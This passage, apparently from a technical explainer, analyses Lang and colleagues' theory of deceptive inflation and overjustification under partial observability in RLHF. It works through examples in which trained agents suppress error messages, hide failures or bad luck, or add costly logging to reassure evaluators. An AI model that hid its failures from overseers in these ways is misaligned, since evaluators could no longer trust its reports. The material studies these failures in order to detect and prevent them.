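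Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and no other result in their paper depends on them. The evaluator would need to know the probability of every action in every state, which nobody can write down for a large neural network. The result is also hard to use as a defence of standard learning, because the evaluator's belief has to change with the policy. For example, p_hide is 1 for an agent that always suppresses errors and 0 for one that always stops. A reward model fits one return function to all the comparisons, which are collected before the final policy exists. Even if the evaluator judges the agent that produced the data correctly, the same judgements may not be correct for the agent that results from training.

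### When the evaluator revises their suspicion between rounds

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on an early model's outputs can become unreliable for the better outputs that come later. Some teams therefore collect new human judgements of the updated model, retrain the reward model and train the policy again, though this is slow and expensive. Repeated rounds would also give evaluators a chance to learn what the agent has been doing.

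The unpublished calculation below extends Lang and colleagues' example to a case they do not analyse. Suppose that after each round someone inspects the computers and tells the evaluator what share of the "drivers only" logs hid a failure. The evaluator uses that share as p_hide in the next round, and training then finds the policy with the highest J_obs. With r = 1 and p_hide starting at 0.5, the first two rounds go as follows.

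| Chance of success | Round | p_hide | J_obs: stop after drivers | J_obs: suppressed | J_obs: open | Policy chosen | Its true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | suppressed | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −5 | 3 | 3.5 | open | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.7 | −2.5 | suppressed | −3.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | −5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | open | −2.5 |

At p = 0.5, one round of bad experience is enough to produce the best policy. But an agent that always tries CUDA openly never leaves a "drivers only" log, so the evaluator learns nothing new about such logs from inspections. If the evaluator remains fully suspicious, the agent keeps trying CUDA openly. If the evaluator's suspicion fades by a tenth each round, it falls from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81. That is below 5/6, so the agent goes back to suppressing errors until the next inspection.

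The result changes again if 1% of episodes always end with the agent honestly stopping after the drivers. When the agent suppresses errors in 10% of episodes, half of those attempts fail, so five in every six silent logs hide a failure, which is exactly the switching point. Training pushes suppression up when it is below 10% and down when it is above, so some suppression persists however carefully the evaluator updates.

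At p = 0.1, the process settles on the open attempt, worth −2.5, although stopping is worth 1. The evaluator's belief is accurate about the agent that suppressed errors, and the later agent never produces a log that would be evidence against it. Less certain beliefs would not help, because a suppressed attempt appears more valuable than stopping for every value of p_hide.

Performative reinforcement learning studies similar situations, in which deploying a policy changes the environment or the rewards that the next policy faces. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces the idea of a stable policy, one that retraining leaves unchanged after the environment has reacted to it. The open attempt at p = 0.1 is stable in this sense if the evaluator stays suspicious. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the rewards and transitions respond smoothly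 to the agent's behaviour and the training objective includes a suitable penalty term. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for environments that also depend on their own previous state, like an evaluator who changes their mind slowly. Both guarantees need a stronger penalty when the environment reacts more sharply. In the driver example, suspicion reacts very sharply, since without honest stops it jumps to 1 as soon as the agent suppresses errors at all.

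Convergence does not guarantee a good policy either. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a simulation with five states and four actions in which repeated retraining started with a policy of choosing actions at random and never changed it, because that policy was already stable. An algorithm that accounted for the environment's reaction found a better policy.

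None of these papers models a human evaluator's beliefs, and neither does existing work on repeated human feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies several rounds of language model training, but a fixed 7-billion-parameter model stands in for the human judges, so their beliefs cannot change. The evaluator in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does adapt. It is a neural network that predicts a policy's performance from its behaviour in a test, and the researchers refit it as the policy changes, which rewards the policy for behaving informatively. They can refit it because they know the returns the policy earns in deployment. An evaluator with only a log would need the inspections assumed above.

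## Telling deceptive inflation from overjustification

In the driver example, standard learning produced one agent that hid its failures from a trusting evaluator and another that gave up real value to reassure a suspicious evaluator. To tell such cases apart, Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's misjudgement of a policy into two errors and compare these with the errors the evaluator would make about the best policy.

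### Two errors and four ways to change them

An episode's overestimation error is how far the evaluator rates it above its true return, and its underestimation error is how far the evaluator rates it below.

E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For any episode, at most one of the overestimation and underestimation errors is above zero. With p_hide = 0.5 and r = 1, the evaluator values every "drivers only" log at −2. An honest stop has a true value of 1, so its underestimation error is 3. A hidden failure has a true value of −5, so its overestimation error is 3. For a policy, E+ is the average overestimation error over the episodes it produces, and E− is the average underestimation error.

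The two averages, E+ and E−, can both be large even when the evaluator's overall judgement is right. The evaluator who knew that the agent stops half the time, and otherwise continues with errors suppressed, correctly valued that policy at 2. But they rated each honest stop 2 too low and each hidden failure 4 too high. Half of the episodes are honest stops and a quarter are hidden failures, so E+ and E− are both 1 and cancel out.

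For every episode, E+(s) − E−(s) equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over the episodes of a policy gives the identity behind everything else in this section:

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E+(π) − E−(π)

An agent can raise its apparent value by doing better work or by making the evaluator overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Overestimation and underestimation can each increase or decrease, which gives four possible changes in the evaluator's errors.

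| Change | Effect on J_obs if J stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E+ rises | Rises | The agent hides a failure that would have been visible |
| E+ falls | Falls | The agent lets an error message through that it used to suppress |
| E− rises | Falls | The agent stops honestly, and a suspicious evaluator sees a cover-up |
| E− falls | Rises | The agent does its work where a suspicious evaluator can see it |

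Training on J_obs favours the first and last changes. The other two can still happen in some episodes if other gains outweigh them.

### The two failures

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref, for which they use the truly optimal policy.

- Deceptive inflation: E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- Overjustification: E−(π) < E−(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

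Emmons illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan with an example from his childhood, when his parents asked him to clean the house and he wanted to go out and play. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because the house looks cleaner than it is. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room, where his parents are watching television, instead of taking a shorter path. His parents then know that he is cleaning, but the cleaning takes longer and he blocks their view.

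The second conditions differ because the failures are bad for different reasons. Correcting an evaluator who underestimates the agent is good in itself, so it counts as a failure only when it comes with a loss of true value. Lang and colleagues describe two common patterns. In one, the agent prefers a less effective action because the evaluator can see it. In the other, the agent uses up something the evaluator cares about, such as time or attention, to provide information that is worth less.

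The definition of deceptive inflation adapts a general one by Peter Park and colleagues, who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. The rise in E+ represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs the outcome pursued. Neither condition refers to intentions, so an agent that suppresses its error messages can meet the definition even if it has no representation of an evaluator.

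The term "overjustification" comes from psychology, where it describes people losing their own motivation for a task after someone starts rewarding them for it. The resemblance is loose, since an agent trained on J_obs has no earlier motivation to lose. Emmons explained that "justify" means to reduce the evaluator's underestimation, and "over" means that the agent does so at the expense of the true task.

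### Why a loss requires at least one of them

Lang et al. prove (Theorem 4.5) that if observations are deterministic and standard learning produces a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy.

To prove it, call the learned policy π and the optimal one π*. Writing out the identity for each and subtracting gives

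J(π*) − J(π) = [E+(π) − E+(π*)] + [E−(π*) − E−(π)] − [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)]

The loss in true value equals the rise in E+ plus the fall in E−, minus the gain in apparent value. The loss is positive because π is not optimal, and the gain in apparent value is at least zero because standard learning picks a policy with the highest J_obs. The rise in E+ and the fall in E− must therefore add up to more than zero, so at least one of them is positive. If E+ has risen, the learned policy has a higher overestimation error and looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If E− has fallen, the learned policy has a lower underestimation error and is truly worse, which is overjustification.

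The proof needs deterministic observations only to show that standard learning maximises J_obs. The rest is arithmetic and applies to any two policies where one is truly worse than the other but looks at least as good.

The learned policy looks at least as good as the optimal one, but deceptive inflation requires it to look strictly better, which leaves a small gap when the two tie. In the driver example with p = 0.5 and r = 1, an evaluator with p_hide of exactly 5/6 gives the open and the suppressed attempt the same apparent value, 3.5. If training ends with suppression, the true value falls from 3.5 to 3 and E+ rises from 0 to 0.5, while J_obs and E− do not change. Neither failure has occurred under the strict definition. Counting ties as deceptive inflation closes the gap.

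### Diagnosing the driver example

The following table compares the truly best policy with the one that standard learning chooses, at three settings with r = 1.

| p | p_hide | Policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Best: try openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Chosen: try with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Best: stop after drivers | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
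| 0.1 | 0.9 | Chosen: try openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Best: stop after drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Chosen: try with errors suppressed | −3.4 | −0.7 | 2.7 | 0 |

In the first pair, half of the suppressed attempts fail, and the evaluator overrates each failure by 3. E+ therefore rises by 1.5 while E− stays at zero, so this is only deceptive inflation. The policy looks better by 1 but is worse by 0.5, and these two changes add up to the 1.5 rise in E+.

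The second pair is an example of overjustification. The evaluator underrates an honest stop by 5.4. The agent removes this error from E− by trying openly, but apparent value rises by only 1.9 because true value falls by 3.5.

For the policy that training chose here, both errors are zero. The evaluator sees every failure and rates every episode correctly, so a developer who compared the ratings of the trained agent's episodes with the truth would find no mistakes. The developer would find the problem only by also checking how the evaluator rates an honest stop, which this agent never makes.

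The third pair meets both definitions. The agent hides a failure in 90% of its episodes, which raises E+ by 2.7. E− falls by 3 because the agent no longer stops honestly in front of an evaluator who suspects it. Adding these two changes and subtracting the 1.3 gain in apparent value gives the true loss of 4.4. Lang and colleagues call this case deceptive inflation and don't mention overjustification.

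### The NumPy example

Silence in the log could hide a bad outcome in the driver example, but in Lang and colleagues' second example it could hide a good one. The agent must install the programming language Python, and may then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, NumPy's installation logs only errors, so a success leaves no message. The agent can also choose verbose logging, which shows a success in detail. The evaluator does not want to read verbose logs, and r is the penalty for having to read them.

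| State | Reward | New line in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | none |
| Python installed | 1 | Python installed |
| NumPy installed quietly | 5 | none |
| NumPy installed with verbose logs | 5 − r | NumPy installed, in detail |
| NumPy failed | −1 | error message |
| Stopped | 0 | none |

(The rewards for NumPy follow from the switching point and errors that Lang and colleagues report. The reward of 1 for Python is a convenient choice, and it cancels out whenever both policies install Python.)

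As before, an episode has three steps after the start, there is no discounting, and NumPy installs with probability p if Python is installed and always fails otherwise. Only two state sequences produce the same log. After installing Python, the agent may have stopped, for a return of 1, or installed NumPy quietly, for a return of 6. Either way, the evaluator sees only that the agent installed Python. They assign probability p_default to the quiet success, so they value this log at 1 + 5p_default.

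The three policies that install Python have these values:

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install Python, stop | 1 | 1 + 5p_default |
| Install Python, try NumPy quietly | 6p | p(1 + 5p_default) |
| Install Python, try NumPy with verbose logs | p(6 − r) | p(6 − r) |

A failed attempt returns 0 in the last two rows, because the reward for Python cancels the penalty for the error. If p is above 1/6, the quiet attempt is truly the best policy, since it beats stopping and avoids the penalty for verbose logs.

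Standard learning never chooses the attempt that logs nothing on success, because its apparent value is only p times that of stopping. Success leaves the same log as stopping and failure leaves a worse one, so the attempt can only make the agent look worse. This holds for every value of p_default, because although a more trusting evaluator gives more credit for a silent log, the agent can produce that log for certain by stopping.

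The choice is therefore between stopping and paying for verbose logs. The apparent values of these two are equal when

p_default = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

At p = 0.5 and r = 1, this is 0.3, and the apparent values on either side of that point are as follows.

| Policy | J | J_obs at p_default = 0.9 | J_obs at p_default = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install Python, stop | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Install Python, try NumPy quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
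| Install Python, try NumPy with verbose logs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At 0.9, the agent stops early and the evaluator assumes it probably installed NumPy. E+ rises from 0 under the best policy to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the agent looks better than the best policy by 2.75, so this is deceptive inflation. The agent actually does worse by 2.

At 0.1, the evaluator considers silent successes very unlikely, so the agent accepts a penalty to produce verbose logs. The evaluator then sees every success, and both errors are zero. Under the best policy, the evaluator would have valued each silent success at 1.5 instead of 6. Half of the attempts succeed, so the underestimation error E− would have been 2.25. This is overjustification because the agent has reduced E− to zero but lowered the true value by 0.5 relative to the best policy.

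The less the evaluator trusts the agent, the larger the penalty r the agent will accept for verbose logging. With p = 0.5 and p_default = 0.1, verbose logs look better than stopping for any r below 3. At r = 2.9 the agent still chooses verbose logs, and its true value is 1.55, about half the value of the quiet attempt. Above 3, it stops after installing Python.

### What the simulations add

Lang and colleagues also ran their simulation for the NumPy example. In all ten training runs, the final policy stopped when p_default was 0.9 and used verbose logs when it was 0.1. They calculated E+ and E− for these policies directly from the environment and the belief matrix, and the values match the ones above. They also varied r and p_default, again with p fixed at 0.5.

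Under the formula, the switching point is then 0.4 − 0.1r, so from r = 4 upwards the agent should never choose verbose logs. But a learner with one reward per state cannot follow the formula exactly. Without Python, the evaluator rates a failed attempt 1 below stopping. With Python, they rate it 1 + 5p_default below stopping, because they give stopping credit for a NumPy installation that may never have happened. The learner has to match both gaps using the rewards for the same two states, failed and stopped, which is impossible unless p_default is 0.

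The learner has to compromise, so it gives stopping after Python less credit than the evaluator does and is too lenient towards a failure after Python. If the evaluator's choices are very noisy (β near 0), the fit becomes a least-squares problem that can be solved by hand, though Lang and colleagues do not do this. At r = 1 the switching point then moves from 0.3 to 0.48, so with p_default at 0.4 the learner would pick verbose logs where the formula predicts stopping. The size of the shift depends on β. Both settings in the ten-run experiment are far enough from 0.3 that the compromise does not change the result.

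This limits how far the theorem applies to real systems, because a reward model that cannot represent G_obs may train a policy that doesn't have the highest J_obs. But the proof only requires the learned policy's J_obs to be at least as high as the optimal policy's, and the policy with verbose logs still meets that condition in this case (2.5 against 1.5).

### When stopping early counts as both

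Stopping after Python with p_default = 0.9 also meets the definition of overjustification. Under the best policy, half of the attempts succeed, and the evaluator values each quiet success at 5.5 instead of 6 because they are only 90% sure of it. E− is therefore 0.25. An agent that always stops has no successes to underrate, so its E− is zero, and its true value is lower than the best policy's. Lang and colleagues' table of simulation results lists both failures for this policy, although their discussion of the example mentions only deceptive inflation.

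The second label is technically correct but misleading. E− falls because stopping early leaves less good work to overlook, not because it justifies the agent's behaviour to the evaluator or gives them evidence of good work. The same thing happened in the driver example at p = 0.1 and p_hide = 0.5, where the agent hid a failure that the evaluator overrated instead of stopping honestly, which the evaluator would have underrated.

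One can check for this by finding what caused E− to fall. With verbose logs, the agent succeeds as often as it would under the best policy and the evaluator now sees the successes, whereas with early stopping the successes no longer happen. The two averages cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at the episodes. Lang and colleagues suggest future work on policies that show both failures and on state sequences with a deceptive part and an overjustified part.

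The definition of overjustification also covers policies that no training process would choose. For example, at the same driver setting, openly trying to install CUDA without the drivers always fails and has a true value of −5. The evaluator rates this policy correctly, so its E− is zero, compared with 3 for the honest stop. It counts as overjustification even though the evaluator rates it lower than the stop. Emmons made a related point to Filan about deception, saying that its definition best fits ordinary intuitions when the policy comes from an optimisation process.

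### Errors without failures, and failures without losses

An evaluator's errors are not by themselves evidence of a failure, because the optimal policy can produce errors too. Lang and colleagues show this in Example D.7, which has four possible outcomes, a, b, c and d. The evaluator cannot tell a from b, or c from d, and considers the two outcomes in each pair equally likely. The agent chooses which outcome to aim for, and in each case one of its choices sometimes fails to produce the outcome it aims for. The example specifies only the order of the rewards, and the numbers below are one choice that fits it.

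| Case | Rewards for a, b, c, d | Unreliable choice | Training chooses | Its true and apparent value | Best choice, with true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3, −20, 2, 1 | d gives b 1% of the time | c | 2 and 1.5 | a, 3 |
| 2 | 3, −20, 2, 4 | d gives b 1% of the time | c | 2 and 3 | d, 3.76 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | a gives d half the time | b | 3 and 3.5 | b, 3 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | b gives d half the time | a | 4 and 3.5 | a, 4 |

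In case 3 the evaluator overrates the agent by 0.5 because they think it might have reached a. The agent is still doing the best it can, and there is no deceptive inflation, since the reference policy produces the same error. In case 1 the evaluator underrates the agent, but the agent is still making a mistake. It avoids a because the evaluator might confuse it with b. This is overjustification, with E− falling from 11.5 to 0.5, although the agent has proved nothing and has only picked an outcome that the evaluator is less likely to mistake for a disaster.

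Cases 1 and 2 differ only in the reward for d. In both, training selects c because c does not resemble b, but the evaluator underrates c in one case and overrates it in the other. Lang and colleagues conclude that J_obs selects for high estimates, not for misleading the evaluator as such. Whether those estimates are too high depends on the alternatives the evaluator has in mind.

Deceptive inflation can also occur without any loss of true value. In the driver example with r = 0, p = 0.5 and p_hide = 0.5, the open and the suppressed attempt both have a true value of 3.5, but the suppressed attempt has an E+ of 1.25 and an apparent value of 4.75. It therefore shows deceptive inflation relative to the open attempt. Since both attempts are optimal, the suppressed attempt could also be the reference, and then it shows no deceptive inflation. When several policies are optimal, the diagnosis can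 depend on which one is the reference.

### Hiding bad luck

An agent can also mislead the evaluator about things it did not cause. Example D.6 has three states, a, b and c, and the evaluator recognises c but cannot tell a from b. The starting state is random. The agent always moves from b to c, and it stays in c until the episode ends. It has a choice only in a, where it can go straight to c or visit b on the way.

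If the agent goes straight from a to c, the evaluator sees one ambiguous state and then c, exactly as if the episode had started in b. If it visits b first, the evaluator sees two ambiguous states in a row and can tell that the episode started in a.

Suppose that starting in a is worth −10, b is worth 1 and c is worth 0, with no discounting. An agent that starts in a should visit b, for a return of −9 instead of −10. But if the evaluator sees only one ambiguous state and thinks it is equally likely to be a or b, they value that record at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5. Training therefore favours going straight to c, which looks 4.5 better than visiting b but is 1 worse. E+ rises by 5.5 in each of these episodes, so this is deceptive inflation, and the agent is hiding its bad start.

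With the signs reversed, a is a lucky event with a reward of 10, and b has a reward of −1. The agent should go straight to c for a return of 10, but the evaluator would then value the record they see at 4.5. If the agent visits b first, its true return is 9 and the evaluator knows it. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 1 unit of reward to show that the episode began well, even though it did nothing to cause the good start.

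The definitions treat both cases the same as hiding a failed installation. That is reasonable for predicting what training does, since the evaluator rates the whole episode, luck included. It fits the everyday meaning of "deception" less well, since people might judge hiding one's own failure more harshly than failing to mention bad luck.

### The choice of reference policy

Filan raised two doubts about using the optimal policy as the reference. One was that a policy could cause false beliefs without meeting the definition of deceptive inflation, as long as it caused fewer than the optimal policy would. This could happen in Case 3 above, where the optimal policy has an E+ of 0.5. No policy with a smaller E+ can show deceptive inflation there, even if it causes false beliefs.

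His other doubt was about an optimal policy that keeps the evaluator unusually well informed as a by-product of doing its job. A learned policy that merely fails to do this might then count as deceptive. But a policy that leaves the evaluator less informed meets the definition only if the missing information makes them overrate the agent more than they would under the optimal policy, and the agent also looks better overall than the optimal policy. If the missing information makes the evaluator underrate the agent, E− rises and neither label applies.

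Emmons said the team had considered thought experiments such as an agent that does nothing when it could have read someone the phone book. Reading it aloud would have taught the person some phone numbers, but calling the idle agent deceptive seems wrong. Measuring only errors about the return leaves out facts the evaluator does not care about. Comparing the agent with the optimal policy, rather than the most informative one, means it has no general duty to teach.

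The team also considered letting the modeller choose any reference policy, but decided against it because the choice changes the meaning of the result so much that a poor choice could easily be misleading. Filan asked whether the theorem would still hold with a different reference policy. Emmons thought it would not, and Filan suggested that listeners find a small counterexample as an exercise.

In the driver example with p = 0.5 and p_hide = 0.5, standard learning chooses the suppressed attempt, which is not optimal. If the reference is the policy that tries CUDA without drivers and with errors suppressed, E+ is 3 for the reference and 1.5 for the learned policy, so there is no deceptive inflation. The learned policy's true return is also higher (3 against −6), so there is no overjustification.

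But the proof shows that much of the theorem still holds. A policy with the highest J_obs looks at least as good as every other policy, so apart from exact ties, it must show one of the two failures relative to any reference policy that is actually better. Nobody knows the optimal policy for most real tasks, so a developer could instead use the recorded behaviour of a careful expert as the reference, if they have good reason to think the expert does better than the trained agent. If the expert does worse, the developer can learn nothing from finding neither failure.

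### A broader definition of deception

The first version of the paper, from February 2024, also defines deception in general, for any measure E of how wrong the evaluator is and any objective u. A policy is deceptive relative to a reference policy if its average E is higher and its value under u is at least as high. Deceptive inflation is the special case where E is the overestimation error and u is the apparent value J_obs. Because the general definition allows ties in u, it also covers the case at p_hide = 5/6 that the narrower definition misses.

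The general definition can cover false beliefs that do not affect the estimated return. For example, E could measure the evaluator's error about whether the agent ever entered a forbidden state. The definition can also cover an agent that makes its work look worse than it is, if E is the underestimation error and u is something the agent gains by looking weak. Deceptive inflation cannot describe that agent, because J_obs falls as E− rises.

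Someone who can freely choose E, u and the reference can classify almost any policy as deceptive by picking an error it increases and an objective it does not lower. Lang and colleagues write that the definition tends to match human intuition when u is the objective the policy was selected for. In this model that objective is J_obs, and using it as u gives the narrower definition again unless the evaluator is wrong about something other than the return.

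### Whether overjustification is always bad

Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where someone takes on a burden to prove a quality that others cannot see directly, as when a job applicant takes a difficult degree to show ability. Emmons agreed that the ideas are close but said that the signaller bears the burden in economics, whereas in overjustification the human bears it and the agent gets a better rating.

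In the NumPy example, the evaluator sees the verbose logs, dislikes them and marks the agent down, so verbose logging no longer benefits the agent once r passes 3. But the agent weighs that penalty against the credit it would get for a silent log, while the evaluator would weigh the verbose logs against a quiet installation that works just as well.

Filan also wondered whether overjustification might sometimes be welcome. Someone who worries about what their AI is doing and has to design the next one may welcome an agent that gives up some performance to keep them informed. In the model, overjustification is never welcome, because the true return already includes everything the evaluator values. If the verbose logs are useful for later decisions, their cost r should be smaller, perhaps even negative. At r = −0.5 and p = 0.5, verbose logs are worth 3.25, compared with 3 for the quiet installation,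 so the agent that produces them is optimal and its behavior no longer counts as overjustification.

The evaluator may not have included the value of information when judging individual episodes. Someone comparing two logs has little reason to consider what the developers could learn from them a year later. The return function that the theory treats as true would then leave out something people want, and an agent could count as overjustifying when it is helping them. The open CUDA attempt at p = 0.1 is hard to defend on these grounds, since it lowers the return by 3.5 per episode and the evaluator mostly learns that an installation with a one in ten chance of success has failed again.

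## Checking whether the true return can be recovered

Standard learning goes wrong because it assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Suppose instead that the learner knows the belief matrix B and the reliability β exactly, knows which logs the evaluator was comparing, and has unlimited comparisons. It can invert the sigmoid as before to get the value the evaluator places on each log, up to a constant. It still has to work out the returns of state sequences from the values of logs. In an online discussion of their paper, Lang and colleagues agreed that a learner who knew the value of every log from the start would face the same problem. In the driver example, the learner would have to work out eight returns from five values.

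Lang and colleagues call a return function feedback-compatible if it would produce exactly the same choice probabilities as the true one. More comparisons cannot distinguish between compatible return functions, so whether the true return can be recovered depends on how much they differ.

### Kernel and image

Multiplying a return function by B averages the returns over the evaluator's beliefs, and some changes to the returns cancel out. For example, if p_hide is 0.5, lowering the return of an honest stop by 3 and raising the return of a hidden failure by 3 leaves the evaluator's value for the "drivers only" log at −2. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes that leave the value of every log the same.

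The learner also knows that a return is a sum of rewards. The matrix Γ turns rewards into returns, so G = Γ·R. It has one row per state sequence and one column per state, and each entry counts the sequence's visits to the state, discounting later visits. The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards can produce. In the driver example, a return function is in im Γ only if installing the drivers first adds the same amount to the return whether the agent then stops, fails openly or hides a failure.

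The ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, the set of changes to the return that some change in rewards can produce and that leave every log's value unchanged.

### Theorem 5.2 and its proof

The theorem says that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

for some G′ in the ambiguity and some constant c. The choices therefore determine the return up to a constant if and only if the ambiguity contains nothing but zero. The theorem covers noisy observations as well as deterministic ones.

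For the proof, suppose first that G̃ and G produce the same choice probabilities. Inverting the sigmoid gives, for every pair of logs,

(B·G̃)(o) − (B·G̃)(o′) = (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)

Holding o′ fixed shows that B·G̃ and B·G differ by the same constant c for every log. Each row of B sums to 1, so averaging a constant gives the constant back, and therefore B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0. The difference G′ = G̃ − G − c is thus in the kernel of B. It is also in the image of Γ, because G̃ and G both come from rewards and so does any constant. With no discounting, a reward of c/(T + 1) in every state adds up to c. With γ below 1, the reward is c(1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ⁺¹). (The paper gives only the second formula, which is undefined at γ = 1, the value in both of its main examples.)

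Conversely, if G̃ = G + G′ + c with G′ in the ambiguity, then B·G̃ = B·G + c, so G̃ and G give the same differences between logs and the same choices.

A nonzero G′ in the ambiguity is never constant, because B maps constants to themselves, not to zero. So any ambiguity means that the learner can be wrong about how episodes compare. Potential shaping, by contrast, changes rewards without changing how policies compare.

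### Sufficient conditions

Corollary C.4 in the paper gives two conditions that may be easier to check, either of which is sufficient for recovering the true return. The first is ker B = {0}, which means that any change to the returns changes the value of some log. The ambiguity is contained in ker B, so it is then zero too. The second is ker(B·Γ) = {0}, which means that any change to the rewards changes the value of some log. A nonzero element of the ambiguity would come from a nonzero change to the rewards that leaves the value of every log unchanged, and this condition rules out such changes.

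Either condition is enough, but neither is necessary, and neither implies the other. In the earlier two-state example where every episode moves from a to b, the evaluator can see everything, so ker B = {0}. But the two rewards can change in ways that cancel out in the return, so ker(B·Γ) ≠ {0}. Lang and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an example about delays, discussed below. The condition on B·Γ is equivalent to recovering the reward in each state up to a constant, which is more than training requires.

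### Turning the theorem into a calculation

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that remain after one removes every row that is a weighted sum of the others. Ordinary linear algebra gives the size of the ambiguity:

dimension of the ambiguity = rank(Γ) − rank(B·Γ)

The reason is that ker(B·Γ) contains all changes to the rewards that leave every log's value the same, and ker Γ contains those that also leave every return the same. The changes in the first set but not the second matter because they alter some return without altering any log's value. A modeller can then proceed as follows.

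1. List every state sequence that could occur if the agent tried every available action, together with the log it produces.
2. Write down Γ and B.
3. Compute the two ranks and subtract. If the result is zero, the return is recoverable.
4. If not, solve B·Γ·R′ = 0 for the changes in reward R′, and discard the ones for which Γ·R′ = 0.
5. Add multiples of the remaining changes to a plausible reward and see which policies become optimal.

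Listing every sequence is impossible in a large environment, but computing the matrix B·Γ requires only the expected number of visits to each state given each log. A sample of logs can be enough, because adding logs never lowers the matrix's rank. If the matrix built from the sample has the same rank as Γ, the ambiguity is zero.

For large environments, it also helps to replace whole sequences with features. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity for an evaluator who judges how strongly certain features are present, and show that it vanishes for belief models that they call complete. The learner can infer the return just as well without knowing the true belief model if it uses a complete model that covers the true one. Roughly, a model covers the true one if a linear map that respects the evaluator's beliefs can translate the evaluator's concepts into the model's.

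### The driver example

With no discounting, each row of Γ counts visits, so the row for SDFₕX has a 1 for the start, the drivers, the hidden failure and the stopped state. The matrix has rank 6 rather than 7, the number of states, because adding 1 to every state's reward and then subtracting 4 from the start's reward changes no return.

Averaging the rows of Γ, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs, gives B·Γ, the expected number of visits to each state given each log. Here q stands for p_hide, and blanks are zeros.

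| Log | S | D | C | Cₕ | F | Fₕ | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 1 | | | | | q | 3 − q |
| Error only | 1 | | | | 1 | | 2 |
| Drivers only | 1 | 1 | | | | q | 2 − q |
| Drivers, then error | 1 | 1 | | | 1 | | 1 |
| Drivers, then CUDA | 1 | 1 | p_W | 1 − p_W | | | 1 |

Subtracting the "empty" row from the "drivers only" row leaves a 1 under D and a −1 under X. Subtracting the "error only" row from the "drivers, then error" row leaves the same result. One of these four rows is therefore redundant, and the matrix has rank 4, so the ambiguity has 6 − 4 = 2 dimensions.

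Lang and colleagues describe one of the two trades, which could be called the success trade. The evaluator sees the same log after an open success and a hidden success, so raising the value of one and lowering the value of the other, in proportion to p_W, does not change the evaluator's feedback. The other trade, which could be called the silence trade, lowers the return of both honest stops by p_hide × u and raises the return of both hidden failures by (1 − p_hide) × u, for any number u.

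The rank count and the silence trade come from an unpublished calculation, so they need to be checked another way. There are eight returns and five logs, and three pairs of sequences share a log. Each pair allows one trade that preserves the value of its log, so ker B has three dimensions. For a trade to come from rewards, installing the drivers must still add the same amount in every case. The two logs with error messages fix that amount, because only one sequence produces each of them. The trade after an empty log must therefore be the same size as the trade after a "drivers only" log. This condition reduces the three dimensions to two, which agrees with the rank count.

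The silence trade exists only because the evaluator is assumed to be equally suspicious of both silent logs. This simplification matters little for standard learning, but it affects what a better learner could recover. If the evaluator instead has a suspicion of 2/7 for an empty log and 1/6 for "drivers only", as the Bayesian evaluator described earlier does, the rank of B·Γ rises to 5 and only the success trade remains.

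With r = 1, the gap between the two logs with error messages is 1, and the gap between the two silent logs is about 1.71. The gaps would be equal if the suspicions were equal, so the extra 0.71 must come from the difference in suspicion, 2/7 − 1/6 = 5/42. Dividing 0.71 by 5/42 gives 6, the true difference in reward between a hidden failure and the stopped state. The division also multiplies any error by 8.4, so an error of 0.1 in the gap between the silent logs produces an error of 0.84 in the penalty for a hidden failure. The learner therefore needs more comparisons when the two suspicions are closer.

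### Compatible returns that favour hiding

The next table shows the true returns and two feedback-compatible alternatives, with p, p_hide and p_W all at 0.5 and r = 1. In the success trade, the return of a hidden success rises by 2 and that of an open success falls by 2. In the silence trade, u is 6.

| | True return | After the success trade | After the silence trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after drivers | 1 | 1 | −2 |
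| Hidden failure | −5 | −5 | −2 |
| Visible failure | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Open success | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Hidden success | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Value of the "drivers only" log | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the "drivers, then CUDA" log | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Policy: install drivers, try openly | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Policy: install drivers, try with errors suppressed | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

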